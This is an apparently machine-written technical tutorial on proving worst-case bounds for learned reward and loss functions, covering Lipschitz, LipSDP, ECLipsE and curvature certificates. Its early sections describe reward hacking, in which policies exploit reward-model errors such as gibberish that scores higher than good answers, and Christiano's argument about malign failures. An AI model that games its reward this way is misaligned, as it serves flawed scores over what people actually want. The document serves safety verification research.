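# Certifying the worst-case behaviour of learned reward and loss functions

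## What it means to certify a learned reward or loss function

A learned reward or loss function is a neural network that outputs a single number, which a second process tries to maximise if it is a reward or minimise if it is a loss. The number stands in for something nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as how helpful an answer is, how realistic an image looks or how close a robot came to finishing its task. The term *learned objective* covers both kinds of function.

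Certifying a learned objective means proving a bound on its output that holds for every input in a stated set, called the input region. The proof matters because a network can be right about nearly all inputs and badly wrong about a few, and optimising for the highest score tends to lead to those few. Most methods for such proofs come from work on image classifiers, and applying them to reward models takes some care in specifying which quantity is bounded.

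### Reward models and the policies trained on them

A reward model is a learned objective that scores the outputs of an AI system, usually a language model. To build one, developers sample two responses to the same prompt x and ask a person which is better. The preferred response is y_w and the other y_l. The network r then learns by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

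loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that the person prefers the first response. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Both depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a maximum score of 40 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores that ordinary good answers get.

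The next stage trains a policy to produce responses that the network scores highly. The training objective is the average reward minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference model. Common algorithms such as GRPO sample a group of responses to one prompt and subtract the group's mean score from each response's score to get its *advantage*. Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

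The reward model usually stays fixed throughout policy training. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, trained four policies for 100 steps each on the same prompts, varying only the frozen reward model. Freezing helps certification because a bound proven once holds for the whole run. It also gives the policy a stationary target, with errors that stay in the same places at every step.

Those errors can be very large, even in a model that does well on benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 26 million preference pairs using only the Bradley–Terry loss. It scores 96.4 on RewardBench and 84.1 on the harder RewardBench 2. Yet Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found gibberish that the model scores at +43.78 on average, compared with +17.48 for answers written by GPT-5. Under the Bradley–Terry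 formula, that 26.3-point gap implies odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

The benchmark results are consistent with the gibberish. These benchmarks measure accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as agreement with the true reward on which of two outputs ranks higher. Accuracy therefore depends only on the signs of the score gaps between the pairs in the benchmark, whereas the policy receives scores on its own outputs, which may look quite different. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly concludes that high accuracy on its benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

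Lukas Fluri, a co-author of a 2025 mathematical analysis of reward learning, illustrates the mechanism with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers come in endless styles, and some style, say one with a cat emoji in place of every space, will hardly ever occur in the training data. Suppose one training example in a million has that style and the model overrates each of them by 100 points. The average error rises by 0.0001, which no one would notice, and the policy has 100 points to gain by adopting the style. (The analysis proves that, for many realistic training distributions, low average error is compatible with high *regret*, the true reward lost by following the resulting policy instead of the best one.)

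### Two meanings of "worst-case loss"

Much of the literature on robust networks speaks of a worst-case loss and means something other than a learned objective. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the standard formulation, a game with two players:

minimise over weights θ the average of [ max over small changes δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ].

Here L is a fixed formula, such as cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving the correct label y a low probability. Only the classifier inside the formula is learned. An adversary alters the input x slightly to make the loss as large as possible, and training adjusts the classifier's weights to keep this maximum loss small.

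In the other sense, the loss is itself the trained network. The critic in a generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to tell real images from generated ones, and a generator is trained to produce images that the critic scores as real. A learned image-similarity measure is fitted to people's judgements of which of two pictures looks closer to a third, and developers may then train an image compressor to make its output similar to the original by that measure. With a loss, the harmful errors are values that are too low, rather than too high as with a reward. A compressor can exploit pictures that look wrong to any viewer but receive a loss near zero, just as a policy can exploit gibberish that receives a high reward.

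Bounding a learned reward or loss is mathematically similar to bounding a fixed formula applied to a network's output. The formula and the network together form a slightly larger network with a scalar output, so a method that bounds one can usually bound the other. The two cases differ in the region of inputs that the bound must cover. An adversary who alters a photograph by a few grey levels stays near a known data point, but an optimiser working on a learned objective may move to any point it can output.

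### Four quantities to bound

We denote an input by z (for a language reward model, a prompt together with a response), the input region by S, and the true reward by r*.

The simplest target is the maximum output, the largest r(z) for z in S. Bounding it requires only the network and the region, with no further human judgement. On its own, though, the bound can be nearly uninformative. A developer who clips every score at 20 automatically has a certificate of 20, but every input that used to score above 20, including gibberish, now scores exactly 20 and still beats the GPT-5 answers at 17.48. Clipping limits how much reward the policy can gain from one mistake, but it leaves the ordering wrong.

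Ideally, a certificate would bound the error, the largest value of |r(z) − r*(z)| in S. When a policy maximises r, overestimates, where r exceeds r*, matter most because the policy moves towards them. Proving a bound on the error requires some statement about r* at every z in S, but r* is known only through people's judgements of a finite number of cases.

A comparison asks for less. For two responses y₁ and y₂, the claim is that r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) stays positive across a set of variations, for instance all paraphrases of y₂. The arbitrary zero of the scale drops out, and the claim concerns the quantity that the Bradley–Terry loss trains. It also fits how policies learn: Ono and colleagues point out that the sign of the advantage determines, to a first approximation, whether an update reinforces a response or suppresses it. (Their own certificate concerns small changes to the network's parameters,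 with the inputs held fixed.)

The remaining quantity is the worst loss near a data point, the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all δ up to some size ε. This is the inner half of the two-player game above. It assumes the label y stays correct throughout the neighbourhood. This assumption is reasonable for faint changes to a photograph but much less so for text, where inserting "not" can reverse the correct label.

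### How far a guarantee reaches

A local certificate covers the neighbourhood of one input, and a global certificate covers the whole domain. For a learned objective, the certified region has to include whatever the optimiser can produce. A proof for the Skywork model that covers only fluent English answers could be correct and still not apply to the gibberish.

A deterministic certificate allows no exceptions, whereas "probabilistic" can refer to two different claims. The first concerns most inputs. If 3,000 independent draws from some distribution all score below 20, then with 95% confidence no more than 0.1% of that distribution scores 20 or above. This is useful for inputs that come from the distribution, though rare failures can still add up over many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language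 models billions of times a day; a failure rate of one in a hundred million would produce ten failures per billion queries. The claim is weak against an optimiser, which does not draw inputs at random.

The other claim covers every input in the region, and its probability is the chance that the procedure produces a correct bound. Randomised smoothing makes this kind of claim. It replaces a classifier with its majority vote under random noise added to the input, and gives a radius within which no change to the input can alter that vote. The method estimates this vote by sampling, so the stated radius has a small, known chance of being too large. If that chance is one in a thousand or less, the guarantee is nearly as good as a deterministic one for this purpose.

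### Enclosing the worst case

The worst-case value is the most harmful value that the objective takes in the region. For a reward it is usually the maximum, and computing it exactly is rarely feasible for a network of useful size. One can, however, close in on it from both sides:

r(z′) ≤ max of r(z) over S ≤ U.

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst case, because any input z′ in the region, however it is found, shows that the worst case is at least as bad as r(z′). A certificate U is a proven upper bound. A limited search may give a low r(z′) and a crude proof may give a high U, but both bounds remain valid. The gap between them measures the remaining uncertainty about the worst case.

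Suppose a developer wants to know whether any input scores above a threshold T. If U is at most T, no input does. If r(z′) exceeds T for some known input z′, the answer is yes, and z′ is an example. If U exceeds T but no such input has been found, the question stays open. In this case, people mistake a failed attack for proof that no bad input exists, or a loose certificate for proof that one does. A *sound* method never certifies a false bound. A *complete* method also settles every such question, given enough time.

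### A network with two units

Many networks, and most of those in the verification literature, are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). The unit is off when z is negative, so it outputs 0, and on when z is positive, so it outputs z, which gives its graph a kink at z = 0.

The *gradient* of a network's output lists its slope with respect to each input, and points in the direction in which the output rises fastest. The *Hessian* is a square table of second derivatives, which records how those slopes change as the input changes. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the function bends along its principal directions. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. The gradient is constant and the Hessian is zero within each piece, but neither exists at kinks between pieces where the slope jumps.

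A network with two units is enough to try the methods on:

r(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1.

Each unit is on or off, which makes four cases, and in each case r is a linear formula with an obvious maximum.

| First unit | Second unit | Where | r | Gradient | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2·x1 | (2, 0) | 2, all along the edge x1 = 1 |
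| on | off | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 + x2 | (1, 1) | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 − x2 | (1, −1) | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2. Without working through the cases, we could still bound it. Since x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can each be at most 2, a quick certificate shows that r is at most 4. A quick attack that tries the point (0.9, 0.3) gets 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, so the worst case lies between 1.8 and 4. The upper bound is loose because it treats the units separately, although the first reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and the second only when x2 = −1. An attack that follows the gradient uphill can also fail. It cannot move from a point where both units are off, since the gradient there is zero, and such points make up a quarter of the square.

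Checking all cases gave the exact answer at the cost of four small problems. With 300 units there could be 2^300 cases, around 10^90.

### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the general case for guarantees of this kind in February 2018. He argued that a powerful system that fails catastrophically may do irreversible damage before anyone can step in. Good average performance on the training distribution is therefore not enough, and one needs assurance that the system will never fail *too badly*, even with small probability or on new kinds of input. He thought the difficulty of achieving this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might prove impossible. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also lists formal verification and theoretical guarantees among the ways to justify trust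 in a trained agent.

Christiano distinguished benign failures, where a system performs poorly in a novel situation, from malign ones, where it competently pursues an unintended goal. He hoped to rule out only the malign kind. His example of a case that blurs this distinction is, in effect, a reward model. A system predicts a person's preferences, then searches over all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search works against the person's real preferences. Ordinary inaccuracy, which is harmless in most networks, causes systematic harm when it occurs in a learned objective that something optimises.

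Christiano argues that searching for bad inputs and training them away will leave some failures undiscovered. Suppose that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. Each further failure then takes as much time as all the earlier ones together, and extending the search from a day to a year turns up only eight or nine more. The rest will appear in deployment, which involves far more inputs than any training run. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) later raised the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average capability, and the gibberish result of 2026 fits that expectation.

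Verification would prove that no bad input exists. Christiano saw two difficulties. One, which he called *complexity*, is that it is extremely hard to prove anything about a network that computes something interesting. He replied that developers can train the network to be easy to verify and choose a property that it satisfies by a comfortable margin.

*Specification* worried him more, since it is unclear what statement one should prove. He offered three partial ways out:

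- A learned model of the human overseer could serve as the specification. It never has to run in deployment, so it can be much slower and more reliable than the network under test.
- If the overseer is itself built up in stages from a simpler process, a trusted model of one stage could supply the specification for the next. The problem then remains at the first stage, where the questions might be easier.
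- One could do without an explicit specification and widen what counts as an attack, for example by letting the adversary set the network's internal values as well as its inputs. The wider the set of permitted attacks, the shorter a proof that none succeeds can be.

He considered none of these satisfactory on its own. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* took up the idea of making the adversary's task easier. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic output without first finding an input that causes it.

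One reader of the 2018 argument objected that verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas human judgement is slow and expensive. The reader added that a worst-case proof would need orders of magnitude more queries than training did. Christiano replied that it might not need that many if the property is easy to satisfy and the trained behaviour is hard. The reader conceded that the objection was not a clear obstacle. That seems right, but Christiano's reply depends on finding properties that are both easy to satisfy and worth having.

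Some properties of a learned objective are easier to specify formally than others. "No input in S scores above 20" is a complete specification, and the only difficulty is the computation needed to verify it. "The reward model is never off by more than 1 point" requires the true reward, which more computing power can't supply. Comparisons fall somewhere between, since people can say which response is better for particular pairs and perhaps for simple families of variations. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour: learned scores are easy to obtain but depend on how well the network generalises, while formal guarantees are strong only where the written criterion and its assumptions match the task.

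## Lipschitz bounds on how fast the output can change

Evaluating a network at one input tells us about other inputs only if something limits how fast the score can change between them. The Lipschitz constant is such a limit. For a learned objective r on a given region, it is the smallest number L for which

|r(u) − r(v)| ≤ L·‖u − v‖ for all u and v in the region,

where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Let v be a point x0 whose score we have computed, and the inequality becomes a certificate:

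r(x) ≤ r(x0) + L·‖x − x0‖.

If every point of the region lies within distance R of x0, then U = r(x0) + L·R is an upper bound on r throughout the region. Any proven overestimate of L also works, but an underestimate, such as the steepest slope among sampled points, does not guarantee that U is an upper bound.

The same inequality certifies comparisons between responses. If response y₁ scores m points higher than response y₂, it still scores higher after any change to y₂ smaller than m/L. For example, with a lead of 2 points and L = 4, the ranking holds for any change to y₂ smaller than 0.5.

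For a smooth function on a convex region, L equals the length of the longest gradient, because each step along the straight line from v to u changes the score by at most the gradient's length times the step's length. The same holds for a ReLU network, despite its kinks, because the slopes on either side of each kink are finite.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

Finding the longest gradient of a large network is hard, but bounding it is easy. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review, start from the rule for composed functions: if g changes at most K times as fast as its input, and f at most M times as fast as its own, then g(f(x)) changes at most K·M times as fast as x. A linear layer with weight matrix W stretches a vector by at most its *spectral norm* ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value. Adding a bias shifts both inputs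 equally and changes nothing. A ReLU never stretches a difference, so its constant is 1. A network with weight matrices W₁ to W_N therefore satisfies

L ≤ ‖W_N‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

Other activations have different Lipschitz constants, with 1 for tanh, about 1.13 for GELU and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work used 1 for the sigmoid, which gave valid but unnecessarily loose bounds. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, correcting the constant divides the bound by 4^10, about a million. A residual block, which adds a layer's output to its input, has a constant of at most 1 plus that of the layer. These bounds multiply across blocks, so 24 blocks whose layers each have a constant of 0.5 give a bound of 1.5^24, or about 17,000.

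The product is cheap because it needs only one singular value per layer. It can also be loose, as a network for the absolute value shows:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the second has weights 1 and 1. Both have spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, although the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1. The product is too large because the two units are never on together, so away from the kink a step in x changes only one unit's output. The product would be right if a step could change both outputs in full and in the same direction.

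### Choosing the norm

The product of the layers' spectral norms gives a tighter bound on the two-unit example from earlier, r(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2). The longest of its four gradients, (2, 0), has Euclidean length 2, so L = 2. Each layer again has spectral norm √2, so their product is also 2.

At the centre of the square r is 0, and the corners are √2 away, so the certificate is U = 2√2 ≈ 2.83, compared with a true maximum of 2. The certificate is too high because a Euclidean bound from the centre covers the whole disc of radius √2, which includes points outside the square. At one of these points, (√2, 0), the score is 2.83.

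We can also measure distance by the *maximum norm*, the largest change in any one coordinate. The square is exactly the set of points within distance 1 of the centre in this norm. The Lipschitz constant has to be recomputed because it depends on the norm. If no coordinate moves by more than 1, a linear function changes by at most the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. That sum is 2 on three of the pieces and 0 on the fourth, so L is still 2 and the bound U = 0 + 2·1 = 2 is exact.

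The product of the layer norms gets worse under the same change. In the maximum norm, a matrix's norm is its largest row sum of absolute values. Both layers have norm 2, so the product and the certificate are both 4, no better than bounding the two units separately.

| Norm | Distance to the farthest point | Exact L | Certificate | Product of norms | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 2.83 |
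| Maximum | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In d dimensions, the corner of a cube is √d times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is. An image from the MNIST set of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, so the factor is 28. However, the exact Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm can be up to √d times the Euclidean one, a ratio it reaches when the gradient spreads evenly over the coordinates. The best norm fits the region and keeps the layers' norms small, but these two aims can conflict.

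### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each active unit contributes a fixed vector to the gradient, equal to its input weights times its output weight. Finding L requires finding the set of units whose vectors have the longest sum, among the sets that some input activates together. Whether adding a unit lengthens the sum depends on which units are already included, so choosing units one at a time can miss the best set.

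ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, note that the problem is NP-hard even for such shallow networks. In practice this means that every known exact method takes exponential time on some networks. The difficulty comes from having many inputs as well as many units. With only two inputs, 300 hidden units cut the plane into at most 45,151 pieces, and a computer could check them all. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, up to the 2^300 cases mentioned earlier.

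*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists several exact methods. Some use mixed-integer programming, which represents each unit's on/off state by a variable equal to 0 or 1. Others use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards any case that provably cannot contain the steepest slope. All of them take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is easy in a region so small that no unit switches, because the gradient there is constant and its length is the local Lipschitz constant.

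### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that falls between the crude product and the exact answer. It searches for a Lipschitz bound that can be proved using only limits on the slopes of the activations.

Follow the difference between two inputs through the network. For a single unit, let a be the change in its input and b the change in its output. The slope of a ReLU is between 0 and 1, so b lies between 0 and a, which is equivalent to

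b·(b − a) ≤ 0.

An activation with slopes between α and β likewise satisfies (b − αa)·(b − βa) ≤ 0. LipSDP uses no other information about the activation.

Next, give each unit i a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0. Write Δx for the change in the network's input and Δr for the change in its score, and suppose that

L²·‖Δx‖² − (Δr)² + Σ λ_i·b_i·(b_i − a_i) ≥ 0

for every choice of Δx and of the b_i, including combinations that the network could never produce. For two real inputs the sum over units is zero or negative. The first two terms must then make up for it, so (Δr)² ≤ L²·‖Δx‖², and L is a valid Lipschitz bound.

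It remains to find multipliers that make the inequality hold with the smallest possible L. Every a_i is a linear function of Δx and the b_i, and so is Δr, so the left-hand side is a quadratic form. It is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. This condition is linear in L² and the multipliers, so minimising L² under it is a *semidefinite programme*, a convex problem that has reliable solvers.

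For |x|, one unit's input changes by a and the other's by −a. With both multipliers set to 2 and L = 1, the left-hand side becomes

a² − (b₁ + b₂)² + 2·b₁·(b₁ − a) + 2·b₂·(b₂ + a) = (a − b₁ + b₂)².

Because a square is never negative, LipSDP proves the true constant of 1, where the product bound was 2. In the two-unit example, the product bound is already exact, so LipSDP can't improve on it.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version with extra multipliers that link pairs of units, and reported that their tightest relaxation came very close to a simple lower bound. But ul Abdeen and colleagues cite counterexamples to the linked version, so its figures can be too low to be valid bounds. They use the sound version described above, with one multiplier per unit.

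Even the sound version has a blind spot. Biases cancel when we subtract one input's path from another's, so a LipSDP bound must hold for every possible choice of biases. Consider a staircase with two steps:

g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) − max(0, x − 3).

It rises with slope 1 from 0 to 1, stays flat until 2, rises with slope 1 until 3 and stays flat after that. Its true constant is 1. With other biases, both positive units could be on while both negative ones were off, and the slope would be 2. LipSDP therefore gives 2, and the product gives 4. Adding more steps of this kind leaves the true constant at 1 but increases the LipSDP bound. Kuang and colleagues prove that biases can cause an error proportional to the width of a layer, and that these errors can compound with depth.

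### Solving the problem layer by layer

The other obstacle is network size. Ul Abdeen and colleagues say the time taken by the semidefinite step in their training method grows with the cube of the number of units, so ten times as many units take a thousand times as long. The matrix alone becomes unmanageable, because a network with 30 layers of 10,000 units has 300,000 units, and a full matrix with one row and one column per unit has 90 billion entries.

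Most of those entries are zero, because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, used this pattern to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, without losing accuracy. Fazlyab and colleagues took a cruder approach, cutting the network into short pieces, bounding each piece and multiplying the results. Neither method has closed the gap in computation with the product of norms, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP methods as much less scalable. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, describe a similar trade-off for networks that control machines, where semidefinite proofs grow with the number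 of neurons, while a single Lipschitz number is easy to use but discards information about how the controller and the machine interact.

The ECLipsE family of methods, which Yuezhu Xu and S. Sivaranjani began in 2024, goes through the network one layer at a time. It tests the large matrix by elimination, much as one solves a system of equations by removing variables in turn. Divide the LipSDP condition by L², which rescales the multipliers, and put those of layer i on the diagonal of a matrix Λ_i. For ReLU networks, elimination then produces a sequence of small matrices, starting from the identity M₀ = I:

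M_i = Λ_i − ¼·Λ_i·W_i·M_{i−1}⁻¹·W_iᵀ·Λ_i.

If every M_i has only positive eigenvalues, the network's squared Lipschitz constant is at most the largest eigenvalue of W_N·M_{N−1}⁻¹·W_Nᵀ. Each M_i contains all the information about earlier layers that the calculations for later layers require, so the total computation grows only linearly with depth. The decomposition is exact, but the algorithm chooses each layer's multipliers by considering only the next layer, so for deep networks its bound can be looser than one from a joint search over all multipliers.

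Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, offer three ways to choose the multipliers. The most accurate solves a small semidefinite programme at each layer with a multiplier for every unit. A faster version uses one multiplier per layer, and the fastest computes that multiplier from a formula and needs no solver. On |x| the formula sets the multiplier to 1, where the best value is 2. The resulting bound is √2, roughly midway between LipSDP and the product. The following are Euclidean bounds for the three small functions:

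| Function | Product of norms | ECLipsE formula | LipSDP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Staircase g | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-unit example | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### Using the location of the input region

The October 2025 work also makes the bound local, so it depends on the biases again. Given a ball of inputs, the algorithm evaluates the network at the centre. Before processing each layer, it uses the matrices it has already computed to bound how fast each unit's input can change, then multiplies by the ball's radius. This gives a range for the unit's input around its value at the centre. The ReLU's slope is exactly 1 if the whole range is positive and exactly 0 if it is all negative. Only units whose range includes zero keep the full slope limits of 0 and 1. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope limits never make the optimal LipSDP bound worse.

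In the two-unit example, r = 0.8 at the point (0, 0.8), where the units' inputs are 0.8 and −0.8. Within a disc of radius 0.2 around this point, each input can change by at most 0.2·√2 ≈ 0.28, so one unit stays on and the other stays off. The gradient is therefore (1, 1) on the whole disc, and the local constant is √2. This gives a certificate of 0.8 + 0.28 = 1.08, which is the exact maximum on the disc, while the global constant of 2 would give 1.2. For a disc that covers the whole square, the units' inputs range from −2 to 2, so neither unit is fixed on or off, and the local method gives the same bound as the global constant.

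This is a serious limitation for learned objectives, whose input regions are usually large. Many small balls can cover such a region, but the number needed grows exponentially with the input dimension.

Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods, and local bounds that approach the gradient norm at the centre of the ball as it shrinks. Their smaller random test networks had 5 inputs, 2 outputs, 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 units per layer, so they had at most 1,500 hidden units. They say that the computation required by the original LipSDP grows exponentially with depth, which seems too pessimistic given that *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* describes its running time as polynomial. Either way, LipSDP requires too much computation for large networks.

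### The 2026 defence of the simple product

Kuang and colleagues, two of whom wrote ECLipsE, argue that researchers have given up on the product of norms too early. They accept that it can be very loose, by a factor of anywhere from 100 to more than 10^20 in published comparisons. But they argue that much of this looseness comes from how the network is written down or trained, and can be fixed by changing that.

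Rescaling is the clearest case. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so we can divide a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and multiply its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's function. But a bad choice of c can make the product of norms as large as we like. The natural remedy is to search for the scaling that minimizes this product.

Kuang and colleagues tried this on a three-layer network of width 100 trained on MNIST:

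| Method | Lipschitz bound | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product of norms | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

They expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE. Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. This result comes from a single small network, so the percentage may not hold for others.

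None of the three bounds would certify much over the whole space of images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the farthest image from uniform mid-grey is at a distance of 14, and the ECLipsE bound allows an output to rise by 14 × 17.88 ≈ 250 over that distance. The plain product allows a rise of 375.

Rescaling does not remove every source of looseness. A unit that never turns on blocks any change, but its weights still count towards the product. In one of the paper's examples, the product is a million and the true constant is 0. One layer can also stretch a direction that the next layer shrinks, which raises the product without making the network steeper. Kuang and colleagues propose reducing this looseness by penalising the product during training. Large networks can represent nearly the same function with many different weights, so a penalty can steer training towards weights that give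 a small product.

They combine the penalty with a new activation that replaces each ReLU with a cosine and a sine. The squared slopes of the two always add to 1, so no unit can go dead. On MNIST, the combination reached the lowest training loss at seven of the ten Lipschitz limits they tried. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit, so the advantage is hard to see in the predictions.

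The argument is convincing for networks that nobody has trained yet. A developer who already has a reward model trained without such a penalty can use the rescaling trick on its ReLU layers, but must otherwise accept the looseness that training produced.

### Attention has no global constant

LipSDP and ECLipsE apply to feedforward networks, whereas language reward models are transformers, which also contain attention layers. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of linearly transformed token vectors. A softmax converts dot products between tokens into the weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The input affects both the weights and the vectors being averaged, so the slope can grow with the square of the input's size.

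Three tokens with one coordinate each are enough to see this. Let them be t, s and −s, and set all the layer's internal weights to 1. The softmax gives each token a weight proportional to exp(t · token), so the new value of the first token is

( t·e^(t²) + s·e^(ts) − s·e^(−ts) ) / ( e^(t²) + e^(ts) + e^(−ts) ).

At t = 0 the three weights are equal, however large s is. As t increases slightly, weight moves from −s to s in proportion to s, and each bit of weight that moves shifts the average by an amount also proportional to s. The slope at t = 0 is (1 + 2s²)/3, which equals 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. It grows without bound as s increases, so no finite L covers all inputs. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim and colleagues (2020) traced the problem to this same situation, a token at zero whose attention weights don't depend on the other tokens.

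A limit on the size of the inputs restores a finite constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this costs little in practice, because a real model's input space is finite and hence bounded. That is correct, but a finite constant may still be enormous. Luo and colleagues give a bound due to Castin and co-workers for n tokens whose vectors have length at most δ:

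L ≤ √3 · ‖W_V‖ · √( ‖A‖²·δ⁴·(4n + 1) + n ).

Here W_V is the matrix that transforms the tokens before averaging, and A combines the matrices that produce the dot products. If both norms are 1 and there are 1,000 tokens, the bound is 122 for δ = 1 and about 11,000 for δ = 10.

Transformers usually normalise each token vector before attention, which keeps its length near the square root of its number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates that length is 64, and the formula gives a Lipschitz bound of about 450,000 for one attention layer. Multiplying the bounds for thirty such layers gives around 10^170, not counting the normalisation steps' own constants, so the certificate is valid but too large to be useful.

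The formula has to allow for the worst possible attention weights. Luo and colleagues also describe a 2025 refinement by Yudin and co-workers that includes the slope of the softmax at the actual weights. This slope is small when almost all of a token's attention weight is on one position, so the refined bound can be much lower at a particular input. Certifying a region of inputs would still require a proof that attention stays concentrated throughout it.

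One can also change the attention mechanism. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance, so that each token attends most to tokens close to it, and required the two matrices that are compared (the *query* and *key* matrices) to be equal. They proved that the resulting layer has a finite global Lipschitz constant, and that it may not have one if the two matrices differ. In the three-token example, a token at 0 now gives almost no weight to tokens at 10 and −10, and its slope is 1 instead of 67. This helps only models built with such attention from the start, because swapping it into an existing reward model would change the scores.

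Lipschitz certificates are harder to use for text than for pictures because they cover a continuous region of token vectors, in which actual text occupies only isolated points. A small enough ball around a response contains no other text, so its certificate covers no alternative answer that a policy could write. A ball large enough to contain paraphrases also contains a vast number of vectors that correspond to no text, and the bound has to cover their scores too. If the region is the whole input space, even a perfect bound may be too high to be reassuring. For the Skywork reward model, it could not be lower than 43.78, the average score of the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found.

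## Curvature bounds and the problem of non-smooth networks

A Lipschitz certificate assumes that the score may rise at its steepest possible rate from any starting point. If the network is nearly flat at the starting point and its slope can change only gradually, nearby scores must be much lower than that. A curvature bound M limits how fast the gradient can change:

‖∇r(u) − ∇r(v)‖ ≤ M·‖u − v‖ for all u and v in the region.

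M is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the gradient. Where the Hessian exists, none of its eigenvalues is larger than M in absolute value.

### The second-order certificate

Let g be the gradient at x0, and move away from x0 in a straight line. The slope along the line is at most ‖g‖ at the start and grows by at most M per unit of distance, so after a distance s it is at most ‖g‖ + M·s. Adding up these slopes over a distance ρ gives

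r(x) ≤ r(x0) + ‖g‖·ρ + M·ρ²/2 for every x within ρ of x0.

A Lipschitz bound allows a rise of L·ρ. The second-order bound is lower whenever ρ is below 2(L − ‖g‖)/M. If ‖g‖ = 1, L = 10 and M = 20, the bounds cross at ρ = 0.9.

| Radius ρ | Lipschitz rise | Second-order rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 14 | 140 | 1,974 |

The last row is the distance from uniform mid-grey to the farthest possible MNIST image. The squared term dominates over a region of that size, so the curvature bound is useless unless we first cut the region into small pieces.

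The formula also certifies comparisons. If response y₁ leads y₂ by m points, the lead survives any change to y₂ smaller than

( √(‖g‖² + 2Mm) − ‖g‖ ) / M,

where g is now the gradient at y₂. A lead of 2 points gives a radius of 0.4 with the numbers above, twice the Lipschitz radius m/L = 0.2.

The formula must include the gradient term even when the network looks flat. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that certificates built only from squared and cubic terms can give false radii. At ρ = 0.001 in our example, the squared term alone would limit the rise to 0.00001, but the slope of 1 can produce a rise of 0.001.

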